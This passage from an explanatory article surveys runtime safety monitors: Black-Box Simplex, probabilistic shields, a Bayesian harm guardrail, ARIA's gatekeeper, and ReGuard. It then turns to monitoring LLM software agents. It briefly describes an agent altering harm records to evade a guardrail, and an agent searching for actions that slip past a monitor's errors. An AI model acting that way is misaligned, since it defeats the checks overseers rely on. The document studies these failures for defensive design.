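The machine also follows the stored plan when a check finishes late or a controller stops responding, although it will perform poorly if this happens often. Running the controllers on separate hardware prevents a crash in one of them from stopping the monitor.

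Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s that used neural networks to avoid each other. The networks were a compressed version of a system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft, and nobody had proved that they would prevent collisions. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them all at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. It also kept 15 aircraft just over 1,500 feet apart in a scenario where the networks alone caused a collision.

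These checks may be too slow for a real fleet. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the system made a decision every two seconds. In those two seconds, a computer that simulated 15 aircraft one after another could cover only about the next seven seconds of flight. The aircraft started on a circle 90,000 feet wide and needed nearly two minutes to cross it. Checking further ahead would require faster code or several processors.

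Black-Box Simplex can also work with blending. Its safety proof holds for any nominal command, so the monitor could check a blended command followed by an escape. A faulty backup could then influence the blend but could not make the machine execute a plan that fails the check.

However, the design does not protect against errors in the sensors or the model. If the cart's brakes deliver only 0.8 m/s², the stored plan passes the monitor's check but still ends in a crash.

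### What the rules require

US rules for large passenger aircraft set requirements for automatic functions that can override a pilot. According to the NTSB's report on the 737 MAX, manufacturers must show that their systems comply, usually through a safety assessment that considers single failures and combinations of failures. They classify each hazard as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and must meet stricter design requirements for more serious hazards.

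This makes the classification critical. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", based partly on how it assumed pilots would respond. According to AirlineRatings, the Indonesian investigators found that using a single sensor "met all certification requirements".

The rules also require that pilots can initially counter a failure without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching the system off or by overriding it with the normal controls. Alerts must help the crew identify the problem and decide what to do. Under these requirements, the pilot is the final backup. They do not apply directly to a filter that supervises a learned controller, because the controller must not be able to switch the filter off.

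Slagel and colleagues report that NASA and the standards organisation ASTM have each published guidelines for using runtime assurance in aircraft with untrusted software.

Road vehicles had far fewer requirements at the time of the Tempe crash. When the NTSB published its findings in 2019, the US road safety regulator had no mandatory standards for automated driving systems or automatic emergency braking. Companies could choose whether to submit a safety assessment of their test vehicles, and the regulator did not have to approve it. The NTSB recommended that the regulator require these assessments and evaluate whether each company's safeguards were adequate.

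## Can risk thresholds and blending restrain software agents?

A software agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by sending messages, running commands, buying things or editing files. Most of these actions are discrete, so an agent cannot take them at half strength, as a cart can when it accelerates. The safety theorem for blending does not apply to them because it requires that every average of two allowed commands is also allowed.

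### Mixing probabilities

An agent can still choose between actions at random, so a monitor can average probabilities instead of commands:

chance of an action = (1 − λ) × its chance under the nominal policy + λ × its chance under the backup policy.

Suppose the nominal policy always deletes a file that the user needs, and the backup policy always leaves it alone. If λ is 0.7, the cart brakes gently, at −0.4 m/s², but the agent deletes the entire file 30% of the time. Over ten independent occasions, the chance of at least one deletion is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. To keep that chance at 1%, λ would have to be about 0.999 each time, which is nearly a full override.

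Tying λ to a safety margin does not solve this. On the cart, a bad command uses up a little of the margin, and the monitor corrects it in the next cycle. Deleting data that has no copy uses up the whole margin at once, so for an action like that, λ has to be 1 before the agent acts.

### Shields with a risk limit

The shields described earlier forbid every action after which the environment could force a violation, so they would forbid all available actions if each had some small risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a shield that tolerates limited risk. It uses a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the possible states, the actions in each state and the probability of every outcome. In tests on the arcade game Pac-Man and on service robots, agents with this shield needed far fewer practice runs to learn.

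*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rule for a shield of this kind. For each action, the shield calculates the chance of staying safe for a fixed number of steps if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. It permits the action if this chance is at least 1 − θ, so with θ at 5%, the chance must be at least 95%. If no action passes, the shield permits the safest action and any that are nearly as safe, which lets the agent keep acting but at a risk above the limit.

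This limit applies to each decision separately, so risk can accumulate over a run. Suppose an agent can repeatedly choose between a harmless action and a profitable one with a 1% risk of disaster. With θ at 1%, the monitor allows the profitable action every time. If the agent takes it 100 times, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) limits the total risk instead. The agent starts with a risk budget, for example a 5% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state, and must divide it among the possible outcomes of each action. Suppose an action leads to state A with 90% probability and to state B with 10%, and even the most careful behaviour in B has a 20% risk. B then takes up 0.1 × 20%, or 2 percentage points of the budget. That leaves 3 points for A, so an agent that arrives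 in A continues with a budget of 3/0.9, or 3.3%. If the risk in B were 60%, B alone would take up 6 points, which exceeds the budget, so the shield would forbid the action.

This shield also allows a form of blending, in which the agent chooses at random between a risky and a safe action, as long as the average risk stays within the budget. In the file example, a total budget of 1% lets the agent delete the file with a probability of about 0.1% on each of ten occasions. This limit is guaranteed during and after training, but only if the model is finite and the probabilities are correct for everything that affects safety.

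*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes the last requirement. It estimates a range for each probability from samples and calculates the risk using the worst values in those ranges. The resulting guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. The agent earns more reward as the number of samples grows.

A softer kind of shield makes risky actions less likely without setting a limit. It multiplies each action's probability by the action's estimated chance of being safe, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose an agent picks a risky action 70% of the time and a careful one 30% of the time, and their chances of being safe are 10% and 99%. The products are 0.07 and 0.297, so after rescaling the agent picks the risky action 19% of the time. The risk per decision falls from 63% to 18%. If the estimates are right, this reweighting never increases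 the risk of a decision, but it doesn't guarantee low risk. At 18% per decision, the chance of harm over ten independent decisions is still 86%.

### Blocking actions that are too likely to cause harm

Nobody can list every state and outcome for an agent that works on the open internet. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that assigns probabilities to many theories of how the world works, based on how well each fits the data so far. The guardrail rejects an action if the chance of harm exceeds a threshold under the most cautious plausible theory.

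| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 50% |

In this example, the average chance of harm is 6.2%, so a monitor that compares the average with a 10% threshold would allow the action. But if theory C is true, the action causes harm half the time. The cautious guardrail uses C's estimate, so it rejects the action.

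The result depends on which theories count as plausible. In one version, a theory counts if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more likely theories. With α at 0.05, C counts because its probability, 10%, is more than 5%. With α at 0.2, C does not count, so the highest remaining estimate is 2% and the action passes.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate never falls below the true chance of harm. The proof assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and that α is smaller than δ times the probability the system gave that theory before seeing any data. The second condition can make α tiny. Their experiment started with 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee would require an α below 0.00005.

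In the experiment, a program repeatedly chose one of ten options and received a random reward, for up to 25 rounds. A reward above a certain level counted as an explosion and ended the game. At very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every option, so explosions were rare and the program earned little reward. At α close to 1, it rejected few options and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average over all theories.

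Even a guardrail that knew the true chance of harm allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10%. A 10% risk in each of 25 rounds adds up to a 93% chance of an explosion. To keep the total at 1%, the threshold would have to be about 0.04% per round. An agent that takes thousands of actions would need a far lower threshold, and the risk estimates would have to be accurate at that level.

Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open, including how to limit excessive caution, how to find the cautious theory quickly enough and how to turn a written description of harm into probabilities. They also discuss tampering. The theory "this action causes harm" and the theory "this action causes *recorded* harm" fit the data equally well as long as the records are correct. An agent could therefore avoid harm under the second theory by altering the records. They suggest counting tampering as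 harm and making α small enough to keep both theories in consideration.

### The gatekeeper in Safeguarded AI

The British research funding agency ARIA started a programme to build a guardrail with mathematical proofs. Dalrymple (2024) calls this guardrail a gatekeeper in *Safeguarded AI*, but it is different from the `gatekeeper` algorithm that searches for a late switching time. In his plan, people and AI systems together write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a definition of safety. An AI system then searches for a proof that the agent will meet this definition, and a simple, verified program checks the proof. For example, the definition could require a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the agent harms someone who would have been unharmed if the agent had done nothing.

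The main plan was to check a whole system before its release, but Dalrymple also describes a version for use during operation. This version uses hard switching, as in Black-Box Simplex, but the verifier only has to certify that the backup would very probably succeed.

ARIA has since cancelled the planned machine-learning work. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 (May 2026), the programme's new director, Ammann, reported that the £18 million for that work had gone to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also thought timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

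The programme's first application is cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists open funding for it. A controller with a monitor and a backup for physical systems, such as energy networks, remains one possible later application. The programme is due to end in late 2027. A gatekeeper for general software agents therefore remains a proposal, and its original sponsor no longer treats it as the main goal.

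### Recoverable conversations

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) applies the idea of a recoverable set to dialogue. In its example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl. The sentence is harmless in itself, so a filter that considers only its content would pass it. But the child may choose a metal bowl and put it in the microwave, so a filter that predicts what the child may do next would change the sentence to "take a microwave-safe bowl".

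The conversation is recoverable while the child is holding the bowl, because the chatbot can still add a warning, but it may not be once the child has started the microwave and stopped reading.

Bajcsy and Fisac build their filter from the usual parts, but the state is the AI system's internal representation of the conversation and its surroundings. Because people are unpredictable, the monitor evaluates every response a person might plausibly give and plans for the worst one.

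Bajcsy and Fisac prove that such a filter keeps the conversation safe whatever the nominal policy proposes, if the conversation starts in a recoverable state and the person's behaviour stays within an assumed range. That range is hard to choose. If it includes every human action, almost any reply could lead to harm, and the chatbot would hardly be able to help. If it is too narrow, people will act outside it. The theorem defines safety by what the AI system can infer, so an injury that the system never detects does not count as a violation. Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurance in the foreseeable future, because learned models come without clear bounds on their errors.

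### Correcting an action instead of refusing it

Most guardrails for language models respond to danger by refusing, but refusal can also be dangerous, for example when the model is steering a car towards an obstacle. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland, Bajcsy, Fisac and colleagues (2025) trained a guardrail called ReGuard that replaces a dangerous action with a corrective one. ReGuard is a small language model that learned by trial and error in a simulator to predict the lowest future safety margin and to choose actions that raise it.

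In the main test, the model read a text description of a simulated car's surroundings and chose to turn left, turn right or go straight. The table shows the results when each controller drove the whole way.

| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with direct access to the simulator's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
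| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard had trained in this simulator, while the two OpenAI models had only received instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is generally safer. ReGuard's monitor recognised only 56% of the actions from which ReGuard's own recovery would fail, and would have approved the rest.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to supervise three other language models by hard switching. It achieved a higher success rate with each than a retrained version of Llama Guard, a guardrail that classifies outputs as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard had fewer recorded failures, but only because the simulation ended whenever it rejected an action, whereas a moving car would have kept going. Adding a recovery policy to Llama Guard hardly helped, since it had learned to detect only actions that cause an immediate crash, and by then it was often too late to recover.

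ReGuard also uses a kind of blending when it generates text. A language model gives each possible next word a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Before the conversion, ReGuard adds β times a word's safety score to its original score. Suppose the only two options are a risky word that scores 2 and a safe word that scores 0, so the model would choose the risky word 88% of the time. If their safety scores are −1 and +1 and β is 2, the totals become 0 and 2, and the model chooses the safe word 88% of the time. The model can still choose the risky word, so this step cannot guarantee safety.

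In another test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by a second language model, whenever the driver was about to do something dangerous. The share of safe arrivals rose from 45% to 64%. With a driver that responded only to urgent warnings, the share rose from 26% to 42%, and 57% of runs still failed. The instructions given to ReGuard included the correct manoeuvre, so the test measured its ability to persuade the driver, not its ability to choose a manoeuvre.

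In the test closest to ordinary office software, an agent on a shopping site had to bring a basket's total below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight baskets, as did GPT-4o without special training. The small model on which ReGuard is based succeeded with five. Eight baskets are too few for a firm conclusion.

### What a software agent lacks

These experiments had a simulator that reported every failure, a margin measured in metres or dollars, and a corrective action to try, but many software agents have none of these.

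**A monitor needs a reliable model of what each action will do.** Two short equations describe the cart's motion, but no equation predicts how a customer will react to an email or what a script will do on an unfamiliar server. A learned model can make such predictions, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that prediction errors can make an unsafe action look acceptable, and that a planner tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. A capable agent that keeps proposing alternatives until one passes will tend to find the monitor's mistakes. This undermines a main advantage of safety filters, that their safety proof holds for any nominal policy.

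The shopping agent's margin is its budget minus the price of the basket, and it shrinks with each item added. Confidentiality has no comparable margin, because the agent can breach it all at once by sending a document to the wrong person. A monitor can estimate the probability of such a mistake, but the estimate may not rise gradually beforehand, so a threshold may give no warning.

Stopping the agent, often the obvious backup, can cause harm. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. The example definition in the original Safeguarded AI plan compares the agent with one that does nothing from the start, not with one that stops partway through a task.

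Engineers can build backup policies for some of a software agent's actions. If a system copies all files before an agent starts work, restoring the copy is a backup policy, and a deletion is recoverable as long as the copy exists. The monitor then only has to check that the copy is intact and out of the agent's reach, and block the deletion otherwise. It doesn't have to estimate the agent's intentions or the file's value. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes works similarly if a person or program checks them during that time. After a recipient has read an email, no backup can undo the disclosure.
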